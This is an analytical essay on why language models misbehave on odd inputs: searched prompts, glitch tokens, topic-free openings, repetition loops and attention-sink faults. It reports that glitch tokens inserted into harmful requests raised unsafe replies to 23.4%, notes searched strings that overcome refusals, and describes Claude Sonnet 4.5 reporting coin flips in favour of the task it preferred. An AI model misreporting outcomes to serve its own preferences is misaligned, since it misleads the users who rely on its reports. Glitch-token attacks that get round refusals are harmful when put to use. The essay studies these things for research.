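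Many evil twins work on networks trained by different companies, although an accidental fault in one network should rarely appear in another. Defenders can reply that the networks may share faults because they have similar designs and learned from similar web text. But a fault that every network learns from the same text is hard to distinguish from a learned routine.

The comparison with a drunk author also fits the harmless strings badly. Drink makes everything an author writes worse, while an effective evil twin gets a coherent reply to a particular question. The keywords in the twin explain much of this, and models also use keywords in ordinary prompts. The defence may still be right about strings that overcome a refusal, since a search with a different target could find different weaknesses. For now, the defence is a reasonable conjecture that experiments could refute.

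### Which prediction fits

These prompts are extremely improbable as text, yet they lead models to produce specific sentences and correct facts rather than fall back to average output. Kang and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, whose predictions moved away from the average on pictures altered to mislead them. But a search rejects strings that produce average output, so the prompts it finds show only that models don't always fall back to the average.

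The text-process prediction also fits the results poorly, at least if the process is noise. Suppose a ten-token prompt has four keywords that are each 50 times as likely to come from a gardener as from a noise program, and six fragments that are each 100 times as likely to come from the noise program. If the two sources start with equal weight, the odds favour noise by 160,000 to one. An exact mixture would continue with noise, and the search would have to remove the fragments to get a sentence about soil. Real searches don't have to remove them, and the models seem to discount the fragments instead of treating them as evidence about the source.

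A defender of the mixture picture could add to the mixture a source that garbles human writing, such as faulty conversion software. This would explain why keywords and junk appear together, but not so easily why Pythia could then produce a clean sentence, because text from that source would probably stay garbled.

The nearest-author prediction is harder to rule out. It is consistent with both keyword effects and transfer, because keywords are evidence about who wrote a text, and models trained on similar text should connect them with similar people. But most of the transfer results come from post-trained models, which reply as an assistant regardless of who wrote the prompt. The base-model experiments measured facts, maths answers and exact continuations, none of which reveals an author's habits or opinions.

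Learned routines fit these results best. A model that continues grammatically from the last token and takes its topic from a few related words would produce most of them. It would respond similarly to natural and searched prompts, as Pythia does, and deleting the rest of a sentence would do little harm. The routines must also be sensitive to the order of nearby tokens, since shuffling does so much damage.

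A stronger test would search for prompts on one base model, starting from arbitrary tokens, and then try them on another model with different training data. The search could target only the topic, leaving spelling, opinions and style free to vary. If many separate continuations of the same prompt shared those traits, and the second model produced them too, that would be evidence for the nearest-author prediction that keywords can't easily explain.

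## Glitch tokens

The prompts found by search were strange combinations of individually familiar tokens. A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that causes trouble by itself. Its text may be harmless, such as a username or part of a long word, yet the model may be unable even to repeat it.

### How a vocabulary entry misses its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a sample of text. Byte-pair encoding gives common strings in that sample their own vocabulary entries. The developers then fix the vocabulary and train the network on another collection, often larger and filtered differently. A string that is rare or absent in the second collection keeps its entry, but the network hardly ever sees it.

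*SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the best-known glitch tokens to a chart of the most prolific members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people post ever-larger numbers. One member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. GPT-4's vocabulary had a single token for most of that name, and the model misread that token as "jndl" or "JDL".

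A single document can be enough to put a token into a model's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the public data used to build the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, and found that "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect name, was in the vocabulary because of one file of solutions to a word game.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of words in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition" (with a leading space) as well as " practitioner" and " practitioners". *A new class of glitch tokens* points out that the tokenizer uses the longer entries whenever it can, so the network almost never receives the fragment by itself.

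Each vocabulary entry has an input vector, which starts as random numbers. In the simplest design, training changes this vector only when the token occurs in the input, so the vector of a token that never occurs stays where it started. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the network's numbers slightly at every step. After *n* steps, the vector of a token that has never occurred is then

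$$e_n = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n \, e_0$$

where *e*<sub>0</sub> is its starting value, *η* the step size and *λ* the strength of the decay. If *ηλ* is 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, half a million steps shrink the vector to about three ten-millionths of its original length.

The network also has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, which helps determine how likely that token is to come next. Training adjusts all the output vectors at every step. A token that never comes next in the training data is always a wrong prediction, so training pushes the output vectors of all such tokens in roughly the same direction. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector for input and output, so an unseen token's vector moves even though the token never appears in the input.

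### The discovery in 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens while grouping the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J by similarity. The same odd strings kept appearing nearest to the centres of the groups. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they describe searching for the strings online, finding little, and asking ChatGPT instead. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute".

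They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a post-trained version of GPT-3, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It responded to some tokens by claiming not to have heard, and to others by spelling out unrelated words or insulting the user. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it sometimes answered "You are a banana." After a further round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. Rumbelow and Watkins considered about 133 of them "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused group was mostly word fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty".

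Those models were post-trained. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) tested three base models by showing them three examples of a string being copied and then a new string to copy. The table gives the percentage copied correctly.

| Base model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 51 | 98 | 94 |
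| GPT-J | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The last column matters most for the author mixture because GPT-J copied all 100 random strings of letters and digits, even though hardly anyone would write one. A tokenizer splits such strings into short, familiar tokens, which a copying routine can handle. So improbable text alone can't explain the models' trouble with the anomalous tokens.

Part of the trouble may be in producing the token rather than reading it. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* offers a partial explanation from geometry, starting from the observation that many of these tokens lie near the centre of all the token vectors. A token's score is, roughly, the product of its output vector and the network's final state *h*. Suppose that a glitch token's vector *v*<sub>g</sub> is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors *v*<sub>i</sub>, with positive weights *a*<sub>i</sub>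 that add up to one. Then

$$h \cdot v_g = \sum_i a_i \, (h \cdot v_i) \le \max_i \, (h \cdot v_i)$$

In every state, some other token scores at least as high as the glitch token, so a model that always picks the most probable token could pick the glitch token only in a tie. The anomalous tokens lie near the centre in GPT2-small but tend to lie at the edge in GPT2-xl, which fits the larger model's better copying. The explanation is less convincing for GPT-J, which has separate output vectors, because its anomalous tokens are central only among the input vectors.

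Post-training doesn't seem to create these oddities. In a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one contributor reports that the base model code-davinci-002 often produced "distribute" and "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Of the related post-trained models, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably produced "distribute", and text-davinci-002 produced "disperse". EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes using such correlations to match several post-trained models with their base models. Results from post-trained models are therefore also evidence about base models, at least for models of that period.

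### Scanning whole vocabularies

The early searches involved a lot of guesswork. Land and Bartolo looked for glitch tokens in the networks' own numbers, in models that were mostly base models. If a model has separate input and output vectors, they ranked its tokens by the length of the input vector, since weight decay leaves unseen tokens with very short ones. Otherwise they started from tokens that they knew to be unused, averaged their output vectors to get a reference *u*, and ranked every token *i* by its cosine distance from it:

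$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

Here *E*<sub>i</sub> is the token's output vector. The distance is near zero if the vector points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. They checked the method on OLMo, an open model whose training data they could count, and the rankings closely tracked how often each token had occurred in that data. When they tested almost the whole vocabulary, over 90% of the tokens that failed were already in the suspicious 2%.

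| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |
| Llama3 8B | OpenAI's, with 28,000 added tokens | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, with about 50,000 added tokens | 2,450 | 2,966 |

The clearest support for the standard explanation of glitch tokens comes from comparing GPT-NeoX and OLMo. They share a tokenizer but were trained on different data, and OLMo has 18 times as many confirmed glitch tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-J also share a tokenizer, and the scan confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

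Rarity isn't the only factor behind glitch tokens. *Glitch token catalog* counted how often tokens appear in OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data. Most of the rare tokens it tested behaved as glitch tokens, but a few known glitch tokens were not rare.

Land and Bartolo also noticed that some special markers, which should have been completely untrained, had evidently appeared in the training data. They suspect that guides and code about language models contained the markers as ordinary text. This makes it more plausible that strings from papers on strange prompts also end up in training data.

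Closed models could be tested only by asking them to repeat candidate glitch tokens exactly. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the candidates, and Claude 2.1 failed on some. The Claude 3 models, which apparently have a new tokenizer, repeated all the old candidates correctly.

### A much broader count in 2026

Recent models still have glitch tokens, and by one definition they are common. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in the vocabularies of ten post-trained models. They asked each model to repeat the token exactly, spell it out, and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. By that definition, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens.

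Land and Bartolo's 556 tokens are only 0.43% of the vocabulary of Llama3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size. The broader definition gives about 40 times as many, and the extra tests explain only part of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, 21 times the narrower count. It repeated another 4,846 but failed to spell them, and it failed only the counting test on 5,447 more.

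Most of the remaining gap comes from how strictly each group defined failure. Tang and colleagues required an exact match. If a model drops a leading space or completes "ignty" to "sovereignty", the token fails, even if its correct form had a probability of 40%. Land and Bartolo would pass that token because 40% is far above their 1% threshold. They also tested only the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, so they couldn't have confirmed more than 2,540 tokens for this model. That cap probably mattered for Qwen1.5, where 83% of the tested tokens failed.

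Many failures in the broad count must reflect limited ability. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has the same vocabulary as the 8B version and was presumably trained on much the same text, but it failed on 15,878 tokens, while the 8B version failed on 22,026. A token's letters aren't visible in its vector, so a model has to learn them indirectly, and larger models seem to do this better. The broad count is a reasonable measure of how reliably models handle single tokens, but a poor estimate of how many tokens received too little training.

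Tang and colleagues also write that the problem persists in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. Their evidence is two posts on the forum LessWrong and a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum. The post they cite for GPT-5 is, according to its title, a study of gpt-oss, a different OpenAI model. The bug report describes an endless repetition loop, which can have other causes. These leads are worth following up, but they are weaker evidence than a scan of a model's vocabulary.

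### The same text in other tokens

Because particular vocabulary entries cause the problem, Tang and colleagues tried replacing them with other tokens that spell the same text. They first deleted the merge rules that create the glitch tokens. This repaired 37% of Llama's glitch tokens and 41% of Qwen's, but broke 10% and 6% of their normal tokens. For example, "rastructure" was a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer also needs it as a step in building "Infrastructure".

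The final method, GlitchPatch, changes neither the tokenizer nor the model's parameters. It replaces only glitch tokens, each with a sequence of normal tokens that decodes to exactly the same bytes. To choose the sequence, a program lists ways to spell the glitch token with normal tokens, tests up to eight of them on the model, and keeps the best one if it also passes a separate set of checks.

On average across the ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens. Fixed rules, such as always undoing a token's last merge or splitting it into single characters, repaired only 32% to 54% on the three models where the researchers compared them.

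Luck in choosing the best of eight splits doesn't seem to explain much of the success. The final tests used different wording from the tests that guided the choice. For Qwen3.8-27B, the program found an acceptable split for 89.2% of the glitch tokens, and 87.5% passed the final tests.

If a language model were a mixture of human authors, it would continue a text the same way however the text was split into tokens. The models' answers changed when the same text was split differently, so a wrong guess about who would write such text can't explain the failures that a new split repairs.

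Nobody would have blamed the author for many of these failures. If a model miscounts the letters in a word, shorter tokens may help simply because they reveal more of the spelling. But the average repair rate was 82% even among tokens that the models had failed to repeat.

Glitch tokens also affect what a model understands. Asked about "fortawesome", which its tokenizer treats as one token, one model described a game about building forts. When given the same word split into smaller tokens, it correctly described a library of icons. Splitting the tokens raised the average accuracy of five models from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about entities with glitch tokens in their names.

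Defining the mixture over tokens instead of texts, as seemed necessary for the base models that responded to single-letter tokens with misspellings, doesn't explain why models do better when a glitch token is split. A defender could suggest that the glitch token might be the sequence nobody produces, but GPT-2's tokenizer always converts " SolidGoldMagikarp" to the single token and never to the split version. The split version should therefore be even less plausible than the glitch token under a mixture over whole token sequences. The models do better with it because they learned the pieces from other words, so the explanation lies in the network's training and not in who wrote the prompt.

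### Whether the model received the evidence

A better reply is that the two prompts look identical to a human, but the network receives only vectors, and an untrained vector may carry no information about the word. The model is then like someone reading a letter with one word blotted out. It may be very good at inferring authors and still fail because it never received the evidence.

This reply makes a prediction. Let *c* be the readable part of the prompt and *s* a word that could be under the blot. An ideal reader would average over the possibilities:

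$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_s p(s \mid c) \, p(y \mid s, c)$$

Some of the evidence fits. "I can't hear you" is a sensible response to a request with the key word missing. Tang and colleagues also found that splitting a glitch token made the ordinary text after it easier to predict, reducing the total loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8% on average. If that loss was 2 nats per token beforehand, the total fell by about 2.4 nats, which makes the whole continuation roughly 11 times as probable. Readers who recover a missing word should also find the text after it easier to predict, whether or not they think about authors.

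Rumbelow and Watkins found that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat glitch tokens, it reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". If the tokens' vectors carried no information, it should have given much the same answer for every glitch token. In these cases the model seems to have received false evidence about which word was there, like a reader looking at an ink blot that happens to resemble a particular word.

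Davinci-instruct-beta behaved a little more like a reader with a default guess. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of its responses, across many different glitch tokens, contained " newcom". But " newcom" is a strange default, since it's only a fragment of "newcomer", and an ideal reader would choose something more common.

An ideal reader who knew that some vectors were meaningless would ignore them. A network has little chance to learn this, because those tokens hardly ever occur in training. It processes their leftover numbers like any other vector, and they may happen to resemble those of a real word. Some of these vectors may also contain traces of real training. Given " Smartstocks", the name of another r/counting member, a model returned "Followers" and, a couple of weeks later, "406". The number may reflect the member's prolific counting, but one example could easily be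 a coincidence.

The reply therefore saves the author mixture only by narrowing it. A defender can reasonably say that the mixture describes how a model uses the words it has read, and that a separate process does the reading. But the mixture then gives no prediction for glitch tokens until someone has explained what the model reads in their place.

The repairs also help the persona selection model, which needed an independent way to recognise faults in the network. If an output disappears when the same text is split into different tokens, the Assistant's character is less likely to have caused it. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, three post-trained models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. The rate was 6.1% when the glitch tokens were split. The check isn't perfect, because an unusual split can itself affect a model's behaviour.

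The repair experiments all used post-trained models. A researcher could run the same test on the base model GPT-J by splitting " SolidGoldMagikarp" into smaller pieces, avoiding "GoldMagikarp", which is also an anomalous token. To distinguish missing evidence from false evidence, the researcher could put each of a thousand ordinary words in the same position in turn and average the model's predictions. If the glitch token gave nearly the same predictions as that average, the model would be treating it as missing evidence, but if the predictions strongly favoured some unrelated word, the model would be misreading the token.

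## Near-empty prompts, repeated words and fragments of machine formats

A prompt that consists only of the word "Actually," poses the opposite problem to a glitch token. Nearly every author in the mixture could have written it, so the likelihoods in the formula are almost equal and cancel out, leaving each author with roughly their prior weight. The author mixture therefore predicts that many continuations of such a prompt, taken together, will look like a random selection of training documents.

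### Thirty-six openings without a topic

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, ran nearly this experiment. They wrote 36 openings that name no topic, in six styles. "Let's break this down." imitates step-by-step reasoning, "This article presents," imitates an academic summary, and the barest openings are just punctuation. Sixteen models from four families produced 256,000 continuations, 16,000 per model, each up to 4,096 tokens long. The prompts left out the chat markers that show a post-trained model where the user's message ends and the reply begins. With those markers, the models often just asked what the user had in mind.

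A language model then labelled the topic of each sample. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, 27.1% of samples were on programming and 24.6% on mathematics. Llama's most common topic was literature, at 9.1%, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming samples rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
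| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Two other labelling models disagreed with the first on about a quarter of the samples they checked, but the differences between families remained. A simple classifier could identify the family from a single sample 80.4% of the time.

The style of the opening also affected the topic. Openings like "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings, step-by-step openings and bare punctuation mostly led to mathematics and programming. We would expect the first result from a model that infers a source, since many biomedical papers begin with a summary of that kind. We would also expect it from word association, because "article" and "presents" are common in such papers.

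### Comparisons with a control

All sixteen models are post-trained, so these topic shares may not measure the prior weights in each model's mixture. Developers train such models heavily on mathematics and programming problems, so GPT-OSS's preferences may come from post-training rather than from its original training text. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions reflect exam data in its training, but their results can't show when the model learned from it.

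The experiment shows that the families differ, because all the models had the same openings and sampling settings. Finding out why would require varying one possible cause at a time. The obvious control is to give the same 36 openings to a base model and its post-trained version. Olmo 3 would suit this test because its developers published the composition of its training data, so a researcher could also compare the base model's topics with each topic's share of that data. Those shares should be counted in documents rather than tokens, because the model is starting a new document, and a long academic paper contains many tokens but only one beginning.

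Kwon and Zou did include one such control. They asked fourteen models to "Write a metaphor about time." With chat formatting, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, answers to the same request also compared time to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Since only the formatting had changed, it must have narrowed the range of answers.

*The persona selection model* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is post-trained, with its base model. Both models continued a message in which a user promises the assistant a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then begins to report the result. Sonnet 4.5 continued one such message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of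 about 50%.

The comparison with the base model makes post-training the likely cause of the 88%. Without it, the figure could have come from a habit of writing "heads", which Gupta and colleagues found in other models. The result is also a reason for caution about Kwon and Zou's samples, because it shows that removing the chat formatting doesn't turn a post-trained model back into a base model. The assistant's preferences affected text in the user's own message, even though Marks and colleagues say that, in their experience, post-trained models write much like base models outside a chat.

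### A cat poem in a notebook file

Marks and colleagues give two examples of models that continued a prompt as if it were part of a computer file. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 received the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. It added a full stop, closed a quotation mark and several brackets, then listed the programming language, its version number (3.12.7) and the file format. These are the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook, a file that stores code and notes together. Software writes them when someone saves the file.

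The continuation closes brackets that the prompt never opened, so it makes sense only if other text came before the prompt. Document packing may help explain this, because many training windows begin in the middle of a file, which trains the model to continue text whose beginning is missing.

In the other example, a user of Claude Opus 4.5 sent the message {prompt} in a normal chat. The reply began with the quotation marks that end a block of text in Python. Next came code to call Anthropic's programming interface and return the result, followed by many more lines of code. Programmers write {prompt} as a placeholder that a program later replaces with the user's words. Scripts that send messages to Claude often put that placeholder between the same markers that a real chat uses, so the chat formatting, which usually indicates that the assistant is writing, here also fits a piece of code.

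By Bayes' rule, a single word could outweigh everything else about a chat. Suppose that one context in a million with these markers is a script, that a script has {prompt} in this position one time in ten, and that a real user sends it one time in a billion. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10<sup>−7</sup> for the script and about 10<sup>−9</sup> for the real user, so the script is about 100 times as likely.

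Both replies fit the text-process prediction, because each continues a prompt as software or a script would. A version number or a closing bracket doesn't reflect a writer's opinions or style. The human author who best matches the first prompt is presumably someone who wants a cat poem, and that person might have added a deadline or the cat's name. A model that had fallen back on average token frequencies would not have produced valid file syntax. Copying can't explain the start of the notebook either, because the prompt contains no brackets or quotation marks to copy.

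Still, each example is one reply from a post-trained model, and Marks and colleagues don't report how often it occurs. Only the first few tokens are evidence of how the model interpreted the prompt, because the rest of the notebook follows from them. To measure the effect, a researcher could record the probability of that first quotation mark in both the base and the post-trained model, then change "cats" to "dogs" or "Please write me" to "She wrote me". If the model infers from the form of the request that the text belongs to a file, the probability should change little with the animal and a lot with the wording.

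### Why loops last

Models generating text with little guidance sometimes repeat a phrase over and over. Kwon and Zou counted a sample as containing a loop if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters at least five times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. They found loops in 6.8% of all samples. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen.

The loops often consisted of machine formats or stock phrases. GPT-OSS repeated the marks that open and close a block of code, and one Llama sample repeated links to social media accounts. Over a quarter of the loops from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "let me know". A DeepSeek sample repeated a mathematics problem and its solution in a data format that labels one part as human and the other as GPT. The model had either memorised that record or learned the format well enough to generate a new one.

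These figures don't show that near-empty prompts cause loops. To test that, we would need to know how often the same models, with the same settings, loop on ordinary prompts, such as the first paragraph of a news story.

One explanation is that the training data contains a little repetitive text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, prove that even a perfect model can then have a bad text as its single most probable output. Suppose that there are 2<sup>100</sup> good abstracts for a scientific paper, all equally likely, and that a fraction ε of the training examples are replaced by one of ten bad texts. A bad text is more probable than any one good abstract when

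$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2^{100}}$$

which holds for any ε above about 7.9 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. The good abstracts divide their probability among so many alternatives that each one gets almost none. With only 20 good texts, as there might be for the translation of a short sentence, ε would have to exceed a third.

Yoshida and colleagues then used an exact search to find the most probable outputs of real models. The base model LLaMA-7B's top output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and many of its other top outputs repeated the prompt. The exceptions were mostly factual questions with a single answer, as expected from the argument. Two post-trained versions had empty top outputs for 16% and 7.7% of the instructions.

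This explains why searching for the most probable text finds bad text, but it explains loops in sampled text much less well. A perfect model would produce bad text only as often as it occurs in the training data. For this to account for Kwon and Zou's 6.8%, about that share of training documents with similar openings would have to be loops, but some developers, including Olmo 3's, remove very repetitive documents before training.

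Another explanation is that copying reinforces itself. The copying heads that continue a random sequence when it appears a second time also work on text the model has just written. Each repetition gives them one more example to match, which makes the next repetition more likely.

The rule for coin flips gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that a phrase is one token long and that, after *k* repetitions, the model repeats it again with probability

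$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

A loop that has reached ten repetitions then has an 11% chance of reaching a hundred. If the chance of each further repetition were fixed at one half, that chance would be about 10<sup>−27</sup>.

The sampling method makes loops last even longer. Kwon and Zou used a common setting that keeps only the fewest top-ranked tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. In this example, the repeated token reaches 90% after eight repetitions, so the program discards every alternative and the loop can't end. This may be why more than 96% of the loops in their samples ran to the length limit. Running the same prompts without the cut-off would show how much of the looping comes from the sampler rather than the model.

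Self-reinforcing copying is a learned routine, but an exact mixture could behave the same way. Each repetition is evidence that the text comes from a program stuck in a loop, and a Bayesian who doesn't know how persistent that program is would use the same formula. This inference about the source would be wrong, because the model wrote the first repetition itself, perhaps by chance. A model can predict real documents well and still go wrong when it continues its own output, as Greenblatt's argument about prediction and generation implies.

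The two explanations make different predictions when the text gives a reason to stop repeating. A writer who notices a repeated line usually deletes it or moves on, so a model that infers such a writer should stop after a sentence like "I keep repeating myself." The meaning of that sentence would not affect a copying routine.

### Loops after unreadable prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) reports loops that continued after this kind of remark. To create each 40-token prompt without a human author, a program drew random points from the region where a small model's token vectors lie and chose the token nearest to each point. The prompts were jumbles of symbols from many writing systems.

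The repetition tests used ten open-weight models, all post-trained, with each model always outputting its most probable next token. One response from GPT-OSS-20B included "Wait, I'm repeating" and then "Wait, I'm stuck", and repeated the same reasoning for about 19,000 more tokens. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a sensible request for clarification, labelled it final, and then kept revising and finalising it until it reached the limit.

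These responses are hard to explain as imitation of a person, because a person would have stopped. They might imitate another model's reasoning, in which "Wait" often introduces a correction, but a reasoning model that works properly also stops eventually. The copying account fits better, though exact copying isn't enough. In another response, Qwen3.5-9B repeatedly wrote a question about whether to mention that it could write a certain thing, followed by the answer no. It repeated the same sentence with over 370 different words filled in, from "dragon" to "death", which resembles the templated phone directory that Elazar and colleagues found.

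A single stray token in a model's own output can apparently start a loop. One Nemotron response introduced an Arabic symbol that wasn't in the prompt, then repeated it to the end.

Eshra and colleagues also estimated how often highly repetitive responses occur. With prompts drawn from the vectors of Qwen3-0.6B, the rate ranged from 0.6% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But for Qwen3.8-27B the rate fell from 5.0% to 0.09% when they used a different small model to generate the prompts. They warn that the rates depend on the prompts and aren't estimates of how often loops happen in normal use. They chose the quoted responses to illustrate different patterns, so readers can't infer from them which pattern is most common.

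A few of the loops ended. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct repeated a Korean syllable from its prompt thousands of times, then switched to a lion emoji. One Nemotron response was repetition for most of its 14,000 tokens, followed by a question about what the user wanted. The program always chose the most probable token, so these changes weren't due to chance. The growing length of the repetition must have changed the models' predictions.

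### One word repeated a thousand times

Long repetitions can also make a model stop repeating. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that an assistant asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times may eventually break off and write something unrelated. If the model were using a copying routine, or had inferred a looping program, each repetition should make another more likely.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to how a transformer identifies the first token of its input. Many models direct an unusually large share of attention to that token. This pattern, called an attention sink, seems to help them write fluently. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer tends to make each token attend to tokens other than itself. The first token can attend only to itself, because attention only reaches backwards,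 and the result marks it as the first. A neuron in the next layer responds to this mark by adding very large values to the token's internal state, and later layers then attend heavily to that token.

A long run of one word disrupts this process. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens up to that point, and if almost all of them are "poem", the average is nearly the same as for a single "poem" at the start of a text. Suppose ten other words come before the repetitions, and each gets 20 times as much attention as one copy of "poem". After 50 copies, those ten words still get 80% of the attention. After 1,000 copies they get 17%, and after 4,000 under 5%. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the internal state of the last copy converges to that of the word alone.

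The confusion appeared after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 and 1,000 in LLaMA-2, both base models. In the post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, it appeared after 1,200 and 4,000 repetitions, respectively. Switching off the responsible neurons removed most of the unusually large values for both the first token and the repeated ones.

The researchers also made a patch that holds the neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. In their example, the patched model kept repeating "company" as asked. The patch changed scores on five standard tests by less than two points in each of three models, so it did little damage to other abilities. The evidence that the fault causes the unrelated text is weaker than the evidence that the fault exists, because it consists of a few examples rather than a count of how often such text appears with and without the patch.

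Yona and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the account. Some words, including "dust" and "Another", never trigger the fault in LLaMA-2, however often they are repeated. The exact behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA-2, although the other models had similar neurons.

The attention fault explains why models stop repeating, but not why they start. In one LLaMA-1 output, after many copies of "poem", the model began a passage about the United States in the 19th century and was soon repeating sentences about social change. The fault may have ended the first loop, but something else, probably copying, produced the second.

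Marks and colleagues interpret such failures as the assistant character breaking down, after which the model goes back to generating plausible text. The attention fault suggests a more specific explanation. If the last "poem" looks like the first word of a document, the model has in effect received a near-empty prompt, and any document might follow. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model writes about similar topics after a failed repetition and after the single word "poem", and whether the patch removes the similarity.

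The fault poses the same type of problem for the author mixture as a glitch token does. A reader can easily tell the word "poem" written once from the same word repeated a thousand times, and the two suggest very different sources. The network loses that difference too early to use it in inferring the source.

### Neurons that follow token frequencies

These coherent essays, file endings and loops don't look like a fallback to the average, which would resemble a random scattering of common words. But the probabilities for a single next token are a better test of fallback than long samples, because each word the model writes narrows down what can follow.

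Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that affect those probabilities directly. They studied the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-2, apparently all base versions. What they call token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its overall frequency. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of token *y* without the neuron and *f*(*y*) is its frequency, the new probability is

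$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\, f(y)^{a}$$

where *a* depends on how active the neuron is. A positive *a* moves the prediction towards common tokens, and a negative one moves it away. Suppose "the" is 10,000 times as common as "turbot". An *a* of 0.25 then makes "the" ten times as likely relative to "turbot" as it was before.

The more uncertain Pythia 410M was, the closer its predictions were to the overall frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to these frequencies when it is very uncertain. This makes the fallback prediction more credible, because a language model evidently has a mechanism that could produce it. Kang and colleagues had found their version of the fallback mainly in image classifiers.

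However, a model should be uncertain about what follows even a familiar prompt like "Actually,". An author mixture would also predict something close to average frequencies there, because nearly any author could have written the prompt and the formula averages over them. The neurons may just be how a network computes that average.

The last layer also contains entropy neurons, which make the model less confident with little effect on which token it ranks highest. They add to the network's internal state in directions that hardly affect any token's score. The network then rescales the whole state to a standard size, which shrinks the differences between scores. For example, a token whose score is 5 points above another's is about 148 times as likely, but if the rescaling halves that difference, the token is only about 12 times as likely.

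Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues repeated text. They interpret this as a way to avoid confident mistakes when a repetition ends. So the network has neurons that counteract copying as well as heads that copy, and whether it loops may depend on which are stronger. This could partly explain why loop rates differ so much between models, though nobody has compared these neurons in models that loop often and models that rarely do.

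Testing a base model on a prompt of 500 random tokens would again distinguish fallback from source inference. If the model then favours common tokens instead of giving all tokens equal probability, and switching off the token frequency neurons weakens that preference, then fallback is the right description and the neurons are part of its cause.
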